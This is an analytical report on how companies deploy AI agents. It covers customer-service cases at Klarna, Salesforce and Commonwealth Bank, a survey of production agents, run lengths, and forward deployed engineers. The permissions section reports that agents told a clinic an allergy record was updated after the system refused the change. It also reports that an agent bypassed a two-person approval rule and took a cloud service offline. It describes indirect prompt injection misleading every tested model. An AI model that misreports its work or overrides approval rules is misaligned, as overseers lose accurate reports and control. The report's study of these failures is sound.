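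The fall in repeat inquiries is the best evidence that the assistant solved problems, because customers with unsolved problems tend to come back. Equal satisfaction scores are weaker evidence, because if the assistant answered simple questions while human staff dealt with disputes, the scores would not show how well it could handle disputes.

In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, admitted that the company had given too much weight to cost, which led to "lower quality". Klarna then promised that customers could always reach a person. The Star's *Klarna rethinks AI cost-cutting plan with call for real people* (2025) reports that Klarna had also outsourced more of its operations in the same period, so some of the loss in quality may have come from outsourcing instead of AI.

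Klarna's return to human service was also smaller than many headlines suggested. It began with two people who worked remotely and chose their own hours. According to PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*, Siemiatkowski hoped such workers would eventually replace the few thousand agents Klarna still outsourced. Klarna therefore planned mostly to replace one group of human agents with another, and it kept its AI assistant.

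Klarna later made larger claims for its assistant. In the third quarter of 2025, Siemiatkowski credited it with the work of 853 full-time staff and savings of $60 million, CX Dive (2025) reported. Kate Leggett of the research firm Forrester thought Klarna had "overpivoted" to AI. Klarna has continued to extend AI to new kinds of work, opening a waiting list in November 2026 for a separate personal assistant that shops for customers and handles returns.

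### Salesforce: half the conversations

Salesforce sells an agent called Agentforce and put it on its own help website in early 2025. Salesforce reports that within a few months the agent had handled 2.6 million conversations and resolved 63 per cent of them, and that customers were as satisfied as they were with human staff. These figures are more useful than Klarna's announcement because they separate conversations from resolutions. About 960,000 conversations ended without a resolution. However, Salesforce has an interest in the figures because it sells the product, and the 63 per cent depends on what it counts as resolved.

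Salesforce chief executive Marc Benioff said the company had cut its support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000 by September 2025 (Mitchell, 2025, *Salesforce CEO Pressed on Cutting 4,000 Customer Support Reps*). The AI agent and the human staff had each handled about 1.5 million conversations.

If 9,000 people had previously handled all 3 million conversations, the company had 3,000 staff per million. Afterwards it had about 3,300 per million for the half that people still handled, only 11 per cent more. On this rough estimate, the agent would have taken over a fairly representative half of the work, not just the quickest questions. But the earlier total may have been lower than 3 million, because a chat agent makes it easier to ask questions, which could create new conversations, and a conversation that moves from the agent to a person may be counted twice.

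Salesforce has since moved hundreds of support engineers to other parts of the company and left some vacancies unfilled. The moves account for only part of the 4,000, so most of the others presumably left or lost their jobs.

Salesforce also put more fixed rules around the model. Agent Script, which it introduced in late 2025, lets a company specify the steps that must always happen the same way and leave the rest to the model. In the airline example, a fixed rule could block the cancellation of an uninsured basic-economy ticket after 24 hours, even if the model tried to cancel it. The software in τ-bench's simulated shop already enforces a few such rules, such as rejecting a payment method that isn't in the customer's profile, but the agent has to apply most of the policy without these checks.

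Fixed rules make an agent more consistent on the steps they cover, and pass^k measures that consistency. They suit account changes, where the company can state the conditions in advance. They help much less with disputes where the evidence conflicts, or with situations nobody foresaw.

### Commonwealth Bank: 45 jobs and 2,000 calls

In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank announced that it no longer needed 45 customer-service roles because of its new voice bot. The bank reasoned that AI would deal with "simple queries" (Cyber Daily, *CBA rolls back AI-related job cuts following union and worker backlash*, 2025). It claimed that the bot had cut calls by 2,000 a week (Bloomberg, *Commonwealth Bank Reverses Job Cuts Decision Over AI Chatbots*).

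Staff who belonged to the union gave a very different account in the Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong*, saying that calls were increasing and that the bank was offering overtime and having team leaders answer the phone. The union took the bank to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal. In August the bank withdrew the cuts and apologised. It told HRD in *CBA reverses AI-triggered employee layoffs* that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations".

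Both accounts of the calls could be true. The bot could have answered 2,000 calls a week while total calls rose for some other reason, leaving staff with more work.

But even the bank's own figure does not seem to justify the cuts. Forty-five full-time employees work about 1,700 hours a week. The bot would have saved that much time only if each of the 2,000 calls had taken about 50 minutes, which is very long for a simple query. At 10 minutes a call, it would have saved about 330 hours, or the work of nine people. That is far fewer than 45, although some of the roles may have been part-time and the bank may have had other savings in mind.

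Voice agents were also much weaker than text agents at the time. In August 2025 the best voice agent completed 30 per cent of Sierra's spoken tasks, while the best text models now complete about 85 per cent of the same tasks in writing. A voice agent can mishear a name over street noise, fail to confirm the caller's identity and never reach the request. The bank's bot had a narrower job than the agents in this test, so its success rate may have been much higher.

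### What assistance achieved earlier

Before companies tried to replace support staff with AI, some used it to help those workers. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 support workers at a large software company. The company introduced an AI assistant in stages from 2020, so the researchers could compare workers who had it with workers who did not have it yet. During chats, the assistant suggested replies that workers could use, edit or ignore.

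Workers with the AI assistant resolved 15 per cent more problems per hour on average. The least experienced and least skilled workers gained about twice as much, while the best became only a little faster and the quality of their work fell slightly. The gains were largest for moderately rare problems, which an individual worker had seldom met but which appeared often enough in the company's records for the AI to learn from.

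These results are dated, because the underlying model was far weaker than today's. But they are stronger evidence than any of the three companies' announcements, because they measure resolved problems and include a comparison group. A 15 per cent productivity gain lets a company do the same work in about 13 per cent fewer hours. Salesforce cut staff by 44 per cent, more than three times as much. A company can only make a cut that large if the AI finishes many cases without a person.

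### Failed agents or miscounted work

The reversals may have happened because the agents gave customers bad service, or because the agents did their part of the job but managers overestimated how much of the total work that part was. You would expect companies to withdraw the agents or reduce their share of the work in the first case, and to keep using them while restoring human staff in the second.

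Commonwealth Bank fits the second reading better. The bank admitted an error in assessing the roles, and its own call figure implies savings of far fewer than 45 jobs. The bot could still have performed poorly, though. If many callers failed to get help and rang again, it would have added to the calls staff had to answer.

Klarna's case is more mixed. The assistant's workload grew from 700 to 853 full-time equivalents, which suggests that it worked well enough to keep, and the new recruits were meant to replace outsourced workers. But Siemiatkowski conceded that quality had fallen, and Klarna has not said how much of the decline came from the assistant. CX Dive reported that he also came to see human contact as something customers value in itself, comparing it with handmade furniture in an age of cheap factory goods. If he is right, even an assistant that never made a mistake would leave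 some demand for human service unmet.

Salesforce did not reverse its cuts, so it provides no evidence of a miscount on the same scale. Its use of fixed rules suggests that the model alone was too inconsistent for some steps, and that a company can address this with better software around the model, without changing the model or the number of staff.

The two readings overlap because whether work counts as routine depends partly on how reliable the agent is. An agent that succeeds four times in five could be good enough for answering questions about opening hours, where a wrong answer does little harm. It would be unacceptable for cancelling tickets, even though a trained employee would consider both tasks routine. A manager who classified requests by how easy they were for people could therefore overestimate how much work the agent would take over.

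An agent can also fail because nobody has told it the company's rules. *τ^τ-Bench* (Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) tests whether coding agents can build complete customer-service agents from the records a business might keep, such as manuals, chat transcripts and spreadsheets. Some rules were missing from these records, so the coding agent had to ask a simulated client for them. The best coding agent, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, produced service agents that passed 23.9 per cent of the test conversations, compared with 82.2 per cent for agents designed by experts.

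Both had the same limited choice of models, so most of the difference came from how well the builder understood the business and designed the agent. The coding agents searched the records for keywords instead of reading them, asked the client almost nothing and kept the first design that ran. A company that installs a service agent this way could easily conclude that the model is not good enough, when a better-informed builder could have made it work.

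## What deployed agents look like: a study of 86 systems

Companies that rely on an agent mostly give it much less freedom than agents get in tests. The best evidence for this is *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which combines a survey of people who build agents with interviews of 20 teams. Most of the agents took ten steps or fewer before a person intervened. The limit could be due to weak models, careful design or the effort of checking longer runs.

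### Who answered

Pan and colleagues received 306 survey responses between July and October 2025, through events for agent builders and through LinkedIn, Discord and X. Only 111 people reported what stage their system had reached. The main results come from 86 responses about systems in production or in a pilot. The interviews ran from April to November and covered 14 systems in production and 6 in the final phase of a pilot.

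The sample is skewed towards successful systems. Most respondents were engineers with a strong interest in agents, and the researchers found many of the interviewees through their own contacts. They deliberately left out abandoned projects, so the study can't test the claim that 95 per cent of pilots fail. It also can't show that tight limits made these systems succeed, because the failed ones may have had the same limits. Respondents decided for themselves what counted as an agent, and two colleagues could have described the same system.

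Every question was optional, so most of the findings rest on far fewer than 86 answers.

| Finding | Share | Number |
|---|---|---|
| At most ten steps before a person steps in | 68% | 41 of 60 |
| People evaluate the agent's work | 74% | 23 of 31 |
| Model used as supplied, with no further training | 70% | 14 of 20 interviewed teams |
| Serves people, not other software | 93% | 62 of 67 |
| Can take minutes or longer to respond | 66% | 35 of 53 |
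| Technical performance is the chief difficulty | 38% | 11 of 29 |

Even if the sample were random, 41 out of 60 would be consistent with a true share of about 56 to 79 per cent. The question also covered only the steps within one part of a task, so some agents may take more than ten steps over the whole job.

Pan and colleagues describe the 74 per cent as relying mainly on human evaluation, but respondents could select every method they used, and 52 per cent selected evaluation by a language model. The question also covered testing during development, so the 74 per cent figure doesn't show that a person checks each result. The 66 per cent appears to include the 17 per cent who had set no time limit. "Technical performance" covers speed and scale as well as reliability, so the conclusion that reliability is the main difficulty depends partly on the interviews.

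### Why teams build them this way

About half of the systems served the company's own employees. Several teams chose this so that mistakes would stay inside the company, where an expert could correct them. Most systems that served outside customers also needed users who knew the subject.

An agent's delay seldom matters when the alternative is waiting for a busy colleague. Interviewees pointed out that an agent that takes five minutes is more than ten times as fast as giving the job to someone on the team. Some teams collected requests and ran them overnight. Voice agents are the main exception, because callers expect an immediate answer.

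Most teams used a leading commercial model without training it further. These models could already do most of what the teams needed, and running them cost little compared with employing the nurses and engineers they assisted. Training a model on company data takes a lot of work, and the results may not carry over to the next model.

People evaluate the agents' work largely because few tests for it exist. Of the 20 teams, 15 had no set of test cases with known answers. One team spent months writing about 40 cases, and another team took six months to reach about 100.

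Some teams reduced the checking by having a second language model rate every answer. Highly rated answers go straight to the user. Experts read the rest, plus a sample of the highly rated ones, for example 5 per cent. Suppose an agent produces 1,000 answers a day and the rating model passes 800. The experts then read the 200 rejected answers and a sample of 40, about a quarter of the total. If 2 per cent of the passed answers are wrong, 16 errors a day get past the rating model, and the sample catches fewer than one of them on average. Sampling can therefore show a team how often the rating model passes a wrong answer, but it catches very few of those errors. Missing the rest may be acceptable for questions about office software but not for medical decisions.

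### Approvals, incidents and migrations

One team built an agent that helps nurses with insurance approvals. The agent looks up the patient's coverage, reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary and then identifies risks, always in that order. The team also fixed the aim of each step and the kind of result it should produce, rather than asking the agent simply to get a treatment approved and letting it decide what to look up and when to stop. The agent has some freedom within each step, such as deciding whether a risk needs a person's attention. Fixing the aims and kinds of result presumably makes the agent's work quicker for a nurse to check. No program could replace that check, because an error may not show up until a patient's approval is delayed or someone loses money.

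Another agent investigates incidents where a company's software fails or slows down. It searches several layers of the company's systems for the cause, writes a bug report and proposes a repair. The agent can't change the running systems, so an engineer decides what to do. The team has separated diagnosis, which requires a lot of reading but can do little damage, from repair, where a wrong command could make the failure worse. The agent's steps therefore form a chain, in Demirer and colleagues' sense, which the engineer checks at the end.

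A third agent moves programs to a newer version of Spark, a system for processing large amounts of data. This one can make changes because it works in a copy of the real environment, and software tests the changes before they reach the original. Of the 20 teams, 16 laid out the workflow in advance. Only one let its agent explore freely, and that agent also worked in an isolated environment with strict automatic tests.

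These cases suggest that an agent's freedom depends heavily on how easily someone can check and discard its work. A failed attempt to move a copy of a program to a new version can be discarded with almost no loss, even though the task is not obviously easier than looking up insurance coverage.

### Why a newer model can break a working system

Companies do not automatically benefit when a better model comes out. Some interviewed teams kept old models running alongside new ones because their scaffolds and tests depended on the old model's behavior, and switching suddenly could have made results worse.

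Instructions to an agent tend to grow as a team adds safeguards, exceptions and company rules. About one in eight of the surveyed systems had instructions longer than 10,000 tokens, or very roughly 7,500 words. Some of those rules probably exist to correct the errors of a particular model. For example, a team whose agent kept overlooking foreign currencies might add an emphatic instruction to confirm the currency of every invoice. An agent running on a newer model without this problem might follow the instruction literally and start asking the manager about invoices from local suppliers.

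Three teams had tried to catch such changes with automatic tests but struggled, because an agent can answer the same request in different ways and a program often can't tell which answers are acceptable. Experts may therefore need to check the agent again after an upgrade, so a company could reasonably keep an older model that works.

Newer models are not better at everything, either. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (Sadon, Gruenbaum and colleagues, 2026) tested how 19 models behave in simulated business systems. Claude Sonnet 5 broke a rule or made a false statement in 51 per cent of its runs, compared with 48 per cent for the older Claude Sonnet 4.5. The difference could be due to chance, so a company that upgraded would have seen no clear improvement on this measure.

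### Weak models, prudent design or costly checks

Ritchie and colleagues blamed the ten-step limit on the models. Pan and colleagues call it a deliberate choice by teams to give up some of what an agent could do to make it more dependable. The two explanations overlap, because a team has less reason to limit an agent that never makes mistakes. Interviewees attributed the limits to the difficulty of the problems, the unpredictability of agents' plans, time and cost.

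An agent that gets 99 per cent of steps right has a 10 per cent chance of making at least one error after about ten steps. If it gets 99.9 per cent right, it reaches that chance after about 105 steps. If error rates alone limit how long agents run, better models should therefore lead to much longer runs everywhere. If the limit is the effort of checking their work, runs should lengthen mainly where checking is easy.

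Pan and colleagues also found that prototypes and research systems ran for more steps than deployed ones. Builders of both could buy the same models, so the deployed systems could have run for longer, and teams seem to have tightened the limits before relying on their agents. But nobody depends on a prototype's results, so this doesn't show that the longer runs worked well.

### How long agents ran in 2026

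Newer evidence comes mostly from coding tools. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how long Claude Code worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The median run lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in the autumn of 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell slightly.

Anthropic argues that models can handle more independence than people give them. Its main evidence is that the longest runs got steadily longer, without a jump when a new model came out, which fits the view that users were slowly learning to trust the tool. But run time is a rough measure of independence, because a better model can finish the same work sooner and the mix of users was changing quickly. Anthropic also profits when people hand more work to its agents.

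As users gain experience with the agent, they seem to switch from approving each action to watching for trouble. New users let it act without asking for approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and the most experienced did so in over 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of runs compared with 5 per cent for new users.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) measured the length of runs in actions instead of minutes. In about 400,000 sessions up to April 2026, each user instruction led to around ten actions on average, and sometimes more than 100. Users who seemed to be novices at the task got about five actions per instruction, and experts got about twelve. The length of a run therefore depends partly on how well the user can direct the work. Anthropic left out sessions with no user present, which are a substantial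 share of the total and probably include many of the longest.

In OpenAI's data, its own staff use agents much more than its customers do. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, studied Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other office work. On 11 June 2026, the median OpenAI employee who used it had agents running for a total of 2.5 hours. The heaviest 1 per cent of users reached about 71 hours a day, equivalent to about three agents running around the clock. These totals add up many separate runs, so they don't show that any single agent worked for hours. Outside OpenAI, the median user ran agents only occasionally. During one week, 67 per cent of users at business customers never ran two agents at once, compared with 11 per cent of OpenAI's staff.

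Johnston and colleagues conclude that the user's surroundings matter as well as the model, because people with the same model would otherwise use it in similar ways. This is fair evidence against the view that weak models alone keep runs short. It is weaker evidence that other companies are too slow, because OpenAI's staff can use the tool without limits, know it unusually well and do a lot of software work.

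Agents can now work much longer than this without help. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* describes five research runs in 2026 in which agents worked for 6.5 to 11.7 hours and wrote a paper without asking for advice or permission. A person opened the terminal and supplied the access key, and a second agent restarted the work when it hit usage limits. These runs were a trial, and no customer or payment depended on the outcome.

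In a business setting, people still had to redirect long runs. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) reports on twelve weeks with two systems that ran experiments by themselves. In one system, more than 150 rounds showed that improving one measure of quality always made another worse. The agent's search was useful, but it kept to the approach it had been given. A person got around the problem by adding a separate processing step, which the agent could not have proposed.

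Companies can also limit approval to the riskiest actions. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) found that 36 per cent of the agent set-ups it examined required human approval, mostly for actions that delete something, affect live systems, spend money or contact people outside the organisation. This reduces checking, but a person who steps in late may be unable to repair the damage. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) describes a field experiment at Alibaba in which staff took over customer-service chats when an agent struggled. Service became faster and its quality barely changed. Staff could usually recover a chat after a technical problem, but often had more difficulty when the customer was already upset.

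The short runs of 2025 therefore probably had all three causes. Models made too many errors for teams to let them run unsupervised, and in many kinds of work, checking the output took too much effort to make up for it. In software, where checking takes little effort, the longest runs have become longer. The evidence from coding tools doesn't show whether the insurance team has loosened its limits too.

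### Permissions and hostile instructions

Restricting an agent's access can matter more than restricting how long it runs. Six of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed let their agents read data but not change it. Three used isolated copies of their systems, and one built a software layer that gave the agent only certain functions. Another tried to give the agent the same permissions as the employee using it, but the agent could sometimes get around them when the rules for different tools and documents conflicted.

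In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) collected 695 reported incidents that show what can happen without such limits. In one, Amazon's Kiro agent was assigned to fix a bug and had inherited an engineer's high level of access. It bypassed a rule that two people must approve changes to live systems and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. Wang and colleagues conclude that what people can see, stop and undo depends on how a company sets up the agent as well as on the model. They also warn against relying on approvals alone, because people who have to check a machine's recommendations tend to start accepting them without much scrutiny. The cases come from public incident databases, so they don't show how often agents fail.

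Agents are also vulnerable to indirect prompt injection. An agent has to read emails, support tickets and documents to do its job, and a language model can't reliably separate information from instructions. Someone who can add text to those records may therefore be able to mislead the agent or make it act against the company's interests.

Current models have not solved this problem. In October 2026 Sadon and colleagues gave each of 19 models 41 ordinary business requests, three times each, and blocked every change the agents tried to make. Text that the researchers had planted in the records misled every model at least once. Of the runs that produced an answer, 40 per cent contained some violation, and the best four models had rates of 22 to 24 per cent. The researchers built most of the tasks around a trap, and most of the instructions said nothing about safety, so the rates in normal use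 should be lower. They also built the test on a product called Era by Eon, which may benefit from the attention.

Many of the failures happened without an attacker. The most common was a false statement, typically a claim that the agent had made a change that the system had in fact refused. In one task, an agent had to correct a patient's allergy record and inform the clinic. The system rejected the correction, but in 10 of 57 runs the agent told the clinic that the record was up to date. Sadon and colleagues advise companies to check the system itself after an agent reports a change, and to use software outside the model to enforce rules about confidential data.

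A cautious model does not necessarily solve the problem, because it may do very little work. Amazon's Nova Pro was among the four models with the fewest violations but completed only 25 per cent of its runs correctly. GPT-6 Astra had a similar violation rate and completed 72 per cent correctly.

These risks limit what a company can sensibly hand over, even to a capable agent. In the dispute over the seven chairs, the message comes from a supplier who wants to be paid. If the same agent reads the message and releases the payment, a false statement in the message could cost the company money. The company could let the agent recommend payments but not make them, or let it pay only when fixed software confirms that the order, receipt and invoice match. Both rules are sensible, but they leave the disputed invoices, which take the most time, to a person.

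Companies' agents seem to rarely take irreversible actions. When Anthropic had Claude classify almost a million actions by its customers' agents, only 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible, and 80 per cent of all the actions came from agents with at least one visible safeguard. These figures are approximate because Claude could see only part of each system.

The builders Pan and colleagues surveyed ranked security well below technical performance among their difficulties, although 69 per cent of the 29 who described their data used confidential or sensitive information. Many had already reduced the risk by restricting their agents. The sample would not include projects that a security department had stopped before the pilot, so the survey probably understates how much work companies keep from agents for security reasons.

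## Company knowledge and system access: BBVA and the engineers sent to install agents

BBVA, a large Spanish bank, worked for months on an AI tool for analysing credit risk, but it was right less than 60 per cent of the time. An engineer from OpenAI then helped the bank redesign it, and accuracy rose to 80 per cent. BBVA was already an OpenAI customer, so it probably had access to good models all along but seems to have lacked knowledge of how to build with them. A company also has to connect an agent to its own systems, and in 2026 the firms that sell AI began sending large numbers of engineers to help.

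### From under 60 to 80 per cent

The figures come from Fran Martínez López, who leads risk transformation at BBVA. *全力推动企业部署AI！微软之后，OpenAI成立“FDE公司*, by 赵, summarises the Wall Street Journal report that included these figures. López credited the engineer with showing the team a new way to build the tool, which included agents that review other agents' work.

If the original agents were right 60 per cent of the time and the reviewers account for the whole improvement to 80 per cent, the reviewers would have to correct half of the errors without spoiling any correct answers. That is plausible if they consult documents the first agents overlooked, but much less so if they only reread the same answer.

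But the reviewers may not have caused all of the improvement. López described them as one part of the redesign, and OpenAI may have released a better model during the months of work. The account also leaves out how accuracy was defined, the number of cases and whether analysts now rely on the tool. The case is therefore weak evidence about which change mattered, though it is good evidence that BBVA's first attempt fell short of what was possible.

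At 80 per cent, the tool would still be an assistant. If it analyses 100 borrowers and gets 20 wrong, an analyst who can't tell which 20 has to check all of them. OpenAI describes an earlier BBVA assistant, which may or may not be related, that extracts data from annual reports and press articles and compares a company with its peers. An analyst can easily check an extracted figure against the report it came from, but it may take years to find out whether a borrower will repay. In the lessons OpenAI published about the bank, BBVA recommends that staff experiment with AI "always with humans in the loop".

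BBVA also has a financial interest in the story, because it is an investor in the OpenAI Deployment Company, which OpenAI set up to sell this kind of help (American Banker, *What BBVA and Goldman Sachs get from their new bet on OpenAI*). In *An agentic bank?*, Alexander and Xiao (2026) advise scepticism about claims of AI adoption in general, because nobody has a clear definition of it or a good way to measure the return.

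### What an embedded engineer does

The industry calls these people forward deployed engineers. They are software engineers who work inside a customer's organisation for weeks or months. The data-analysis company Palantir shaped the role and until 2016 had more forward deployed engineers than ordinary software engineers, according to Orosz (2025) in *What are Forward Deployed Engineers, and why are they so in demand?* OpenAI started its own team in 2025 with two people.

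According to OpenAI (2026), a typical project begins with a study of where AI could create the most value. The customer's managers and staff then help choose a few workflows. The engineers design, build and test a system for those workflows and connect the model to the customer's "data, tools, controls, and business processes". A team usually has one to five engineers and stays for a few months to several years.

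In the dispute over seven chairs, an engineer would first have to find the data. The order and the receipt are in the accounting system, but the evidence of a telephone order might be in a shared mailbox or a clerk's notebook. The engineer would then need permission for the agent to read those records and perhaps change some of them. Getting it means persuading whoever is responsible for security, and programming skill is little help with that.

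The agent also needs the rules that nobody has written down. A clerk may know that one supplier always rounds up its deliveries, or that a certain manager orders by telephone and confirms later. Staff could easily state these rules if asked, and an engineer can add them to the agent's instructions in an afternoon. Staff would find it much harder to explain why a particular invoice looks suspicious, because they learned to spot these from hundreds of cases. The best substitute for an explanation may be a collection of past invoices with the clerks' decisions, which the engineer can use to test the agent.

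In *Inside OpenAI's Forward Deployed Engineer Role* (Ojstersek, 2026), Colin Jarvis, who leads the team at OpenAI, described a Japanese company with many old applications. Moving one of them to newer technology can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. An engineer may spend a day with the payments team to learn what the new system has to get right, then start turning the answers into tests the next day. An agent's work on the code becomes easy to check only once those tests exist, because they contain what the payments team knew.

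On the same project, a model kept making simple mistakes when translating between the programming languages COBOL and Java. The engineers told OpenAI's researchers exactly which translations it got wrong and asked for more training examples. Some apparent integration problems are therefore weaknesses in the model, which the company that trains it can correct for every customer.

Engineers also have to change the work around the agent. Anthropic's *Building a new enterprise AI services company* (2026) gives the example of a group of medical practices whose doctors spend hours a day on records, billing codes and insurance approvals. The engineers would sit down with doctors and IT staff and build tools to fit how they already work. This is quicker than redesigning the whole process, but it may keep steps that exist only because a person used to do them.

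Much of this work has to be done on site, so OpenAI's engineers spend about half their time at customers' offices, and about 80 per cent in Japan. Jarvis says they should ideally make themselves unnecessary, and that if a customer needs them again for the same problem, they probably didn't solve it completely. In its job advertisement *Forward Deployed Engineer*, OpenAI likewise says it will judge them by whether customers use the system in production and whether it measurably changes the work.

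### Nine billion dollars of help

Four AI suppliers announced units of this kind between May and July 2026.

| Unit | Money committed | People |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deployment Company | More than $4 billion | About 150 to begin with, about 200 by August |
| Ode, a joint venture of Anthropic and investment firms | $1.5 billion | About 100 to 160 |
| AWS Forward Deployed Engineering | $1 billion | Thousands, according to AWS |
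| Microsoft Frontier Company | $2.5 billion | 6,000 |

OpenAI got its first 150 people by buying the consultancy Tomoro. A second purchase in July was to bring the total to "hundreds", according to Axios' *OpenAI deployment arm to acquire Northslope* (2026). Ode also grew out of an acquisition, that of Fractional AI, a small company the venture bought in May, according to Hellman & Friedman (2026), one of its backers. Ode serves mid-sized businesses, such as regional hospital groups, that can't hire such engineers themselves. The Next Web's *Anthropic and Blackstone bet the next fortune in AI is implementation* reported about 100 engineers there, and Parekh (2026), in *Frontier Labs’ FDE Armies Battle for the Enterprise*, cites a later figure of roughly 160.

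The total of about $9 billion overstates how much new money went into engineering. OpenAI's sum also pays for acquisitions. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, includes marketing funds and credits in its $1 billion, according to Constellation Research's *AWS launches forward deployed engineering unit with $1 billion investment* (2026). Tolomia (2026) reported that most of the 6,000 "industry and engineering experts" Microsoft promised already worked there. Foley's *Microsoft Launches Its Own Forward Deployed Engineering Unit, the ‘Frontier Company’* (2026) adds that some are salespeople and that Microsoft's $2.5 billion may come from existing consulting budgets.

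All four suppliers also make money when customers use more AI. Lane Shelton, an adviser quoted by Foley, compares Microsoft's unit to the help it once gave companies moving to Azure, its cloud service. That help cost customers little or nothing, and Microsoft earned the money back from their later use of Azure. Shelton also warns that an engineer from Microsoft will tend to design a system around Microsoft's plans, which makes Microsoft harder to leave. A supplier could therefore profit from paying for an installation that saves the customer very little.

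The terms on which some of these units operate make that less likely. AWS charges a fixed price tied to results, so it loses money if a project drags on. Ode prefers Claude but uses rival models where Claude isn't suitable. Much of Ode's funding comes from firms that don't sell models. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Blackstone and Hellman & Friedman each put in $300 million, as much as Anthropic did. Both firms own many companies that could use Ode's help, so they have a reason to care whether its work succeeds, although they also profit if Ode simply sells a lot of projects.

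The spending is thus fair evidence that well-informed investors consider installation a serious obstacle. Arnaud Fournier, the Deployment Company's chief technology officer, told the Wall Street Journal that the gap between what models can do and how people use them had never been larger. But the spending can't explain why installation is an obstacle. A company might need engineers because its own staff are slow to change, or because the models can't learn the business without the engineers' help.

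Engineers alone may not be enough if the problem is inside the company. Arun Chandrasekaran of the research firm Gartner doubts that AI labs have the contacts or experience to advise boards on changing a business. OpenAI replies that it talks to boards regularly, but it has also put $150 million into a network of partners, including the consultancies BCG, Bain and Accenture, that are meant to do this advisory work.

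There are also too few engineers to reach most companies. If the Deployment Company's 200 people worked in teams of five, they could serve 40 customers at a time, while more than a million businesses use OpenAI's products. Microsoft could form at most 1,200 such teams, assuming all of the 6,000 are engineers. If each project took 45 days, as Quartz (2026) reports for AWS, those teams could finish just under 10,000 a year. Widespread automation would therefore need either much simpler installation or agents that do most of the installation themselves.

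### What business traffic shows

Individual cases such as BBVA's can't show what companies in general do with AI after installing it. Anthropic's Economic Index gives a broader view, because Anthropic can analyse how businesses use Claude through its API. Most of this use happens inside companies' own software rather than in a chat window.

For its September 2025 report, Anthropic sampled about a million API exchanges from the previous month. Claude matched each one to an O*NET task and classified how the user and Claude divided the work. An exchange counted as automation if the user gave Claude a whole task, or only passed back results such as error messages until the task was done. It counted as augmentation if the user refined the work with Claude, asked to learn something or had Claude check existing work. Automation made up 77 per cent of API use, compared with about half of the conversations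 in Claude's chat application.

The 77 per cent is a share of exchanges with one supplier's models, not of the companies' work or even of their work with AI. The figure also doesn't show whether anyone checked the result. The agent that prepares insurance approvals for nurses might send Claude a dozen requests for one patient, and all of them would look like automation even though a nurse reads the result. The share that nobody checks must be lower than 77 per cent, but the traffic data can't show by how much.

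Anthropic also examined whether companies avoid expensive tasks. Tasks cost more when Claude has to read or write more text. The most common tasks were, if anything, among the more expensive. After adjusting for other differences between tasks, a task that cost 1 per cent more had 0.29 per cent less use. This suggests that price matters less than whether the model can do something valuable. But Anthropic compared different tasks, not the same task at different prices, so the figure can't predict the effect of a price cut.

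The finding about context is the most relevant to the engineers' work. Across tasks, an input that was 1 per cent longer went with an output that was 0.38 per cent longer. At that rate, an output twice as long goes with about six times as much input. Anthropic treats long outputs as a sign of more complex work, and argues that companies will struggle to automate such work if the information it requires is scattered or unwritten.

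Output length is a crude measure of complexity, since a one-word credit decision can depend on a hundred pages. The comparison also can't prove that more context would produce better work, because developers often include text that the model doesn't need. Still, the sample probably understates the problem, because it contains only tasks for which somebody had already gathered the information and sent it to Claude. A task that depended on facts only a retired colleague remembered, for example, would be missing from the sample.

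The automated share fell in Anthropic's 2026 reports, but Anthropic also reclassified some of the use, so the 77 per cent is not a safe starting point for a trend. A fall would not necessarily mean that companies had taken work back from AI. New customers may bring different tasks, and a company that adds a review to an existing system would turn some automation into augmentation while relying on AI as much as before.

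The January 2026 report added estimates of how long each task would take a person and whether Claude succeeded. Success fell to one half for tasks that would take a person about three and a half hours in API use, and about 19 hours in the chat application. One likely reason is that people in a chat divide up the work and correct mistakes along the way, which a program that sends a single request doesn't do. People may also choose chat tasks they expect to go well. Claude made both estimates from the text of the exchange, so they don't show whether anybody could use the result.

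Experience with the tool also seems to help. In the March 2026 report, people who had used Claude for at least six months had about 10 per cent more success in their conversations than newer users. Those who started early may already have been more skilled. But if practice explains even part of the difference, some of the delay in companies comes from staff who are still learning, and a better model would reduce that delay only to the extent that it took less skill to use.

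### Whether organisations are slow

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the fullest argument that organisations determine how quickly work is automated. They separate progress in AI methods from building useful products, and both from adoption, in which people and companies change how they work. Methods can improve in months, but adoption takes much longer because companies have to retrain staff, rearrange work and learn which uses are safe.

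Their best historical evidence is the electric motor. Factory owners at first replaced the central steam engine with a large motor and gained little. The big gains came decades later, when they gave machines their own motors and rearranged the factory to follow the order of production. For most of that time, the motor was not what held them back. The argument is similar to Demirer and colleagues' theory of task chains, but it also includes the cost of rearranging the work, which their theory omits.

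Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that caution can be reasonable. One of their examples is a tool that many American hospitals used to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the developer's own tests, but missed two-thirds of cases when researchers examined it in a hospital. A hospital would have been right to wait for such a study before relying on the tool.

In *For big companies seeking ROI from AI, people matter more than models*, Kahn (2026) reports the futurist Amy Webb's view that large companies have to overcome risk aversion and "learned helplessness" before they see a return on AI. This could explain why a company leaves a proven tool unused, but it is hard to test because, from outside, that looks much the same as refusing a tool that doesn't work.

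New products may avoid some of this delay because they have no old workflow to replace. The National Football League (NFL) worked with AWS engineers on two products that let fans explore its statistics. Its chief information officer, Gary Brantley, said in Amazon's announcement that the products went into production in weeks. Amazon chose this example to promote its own services, but it fits the argument about electricity. The NFL didn't have to persuade a department to give up an established workflow, and an error in a fantasy football tool does much less harm than an error in a loan.

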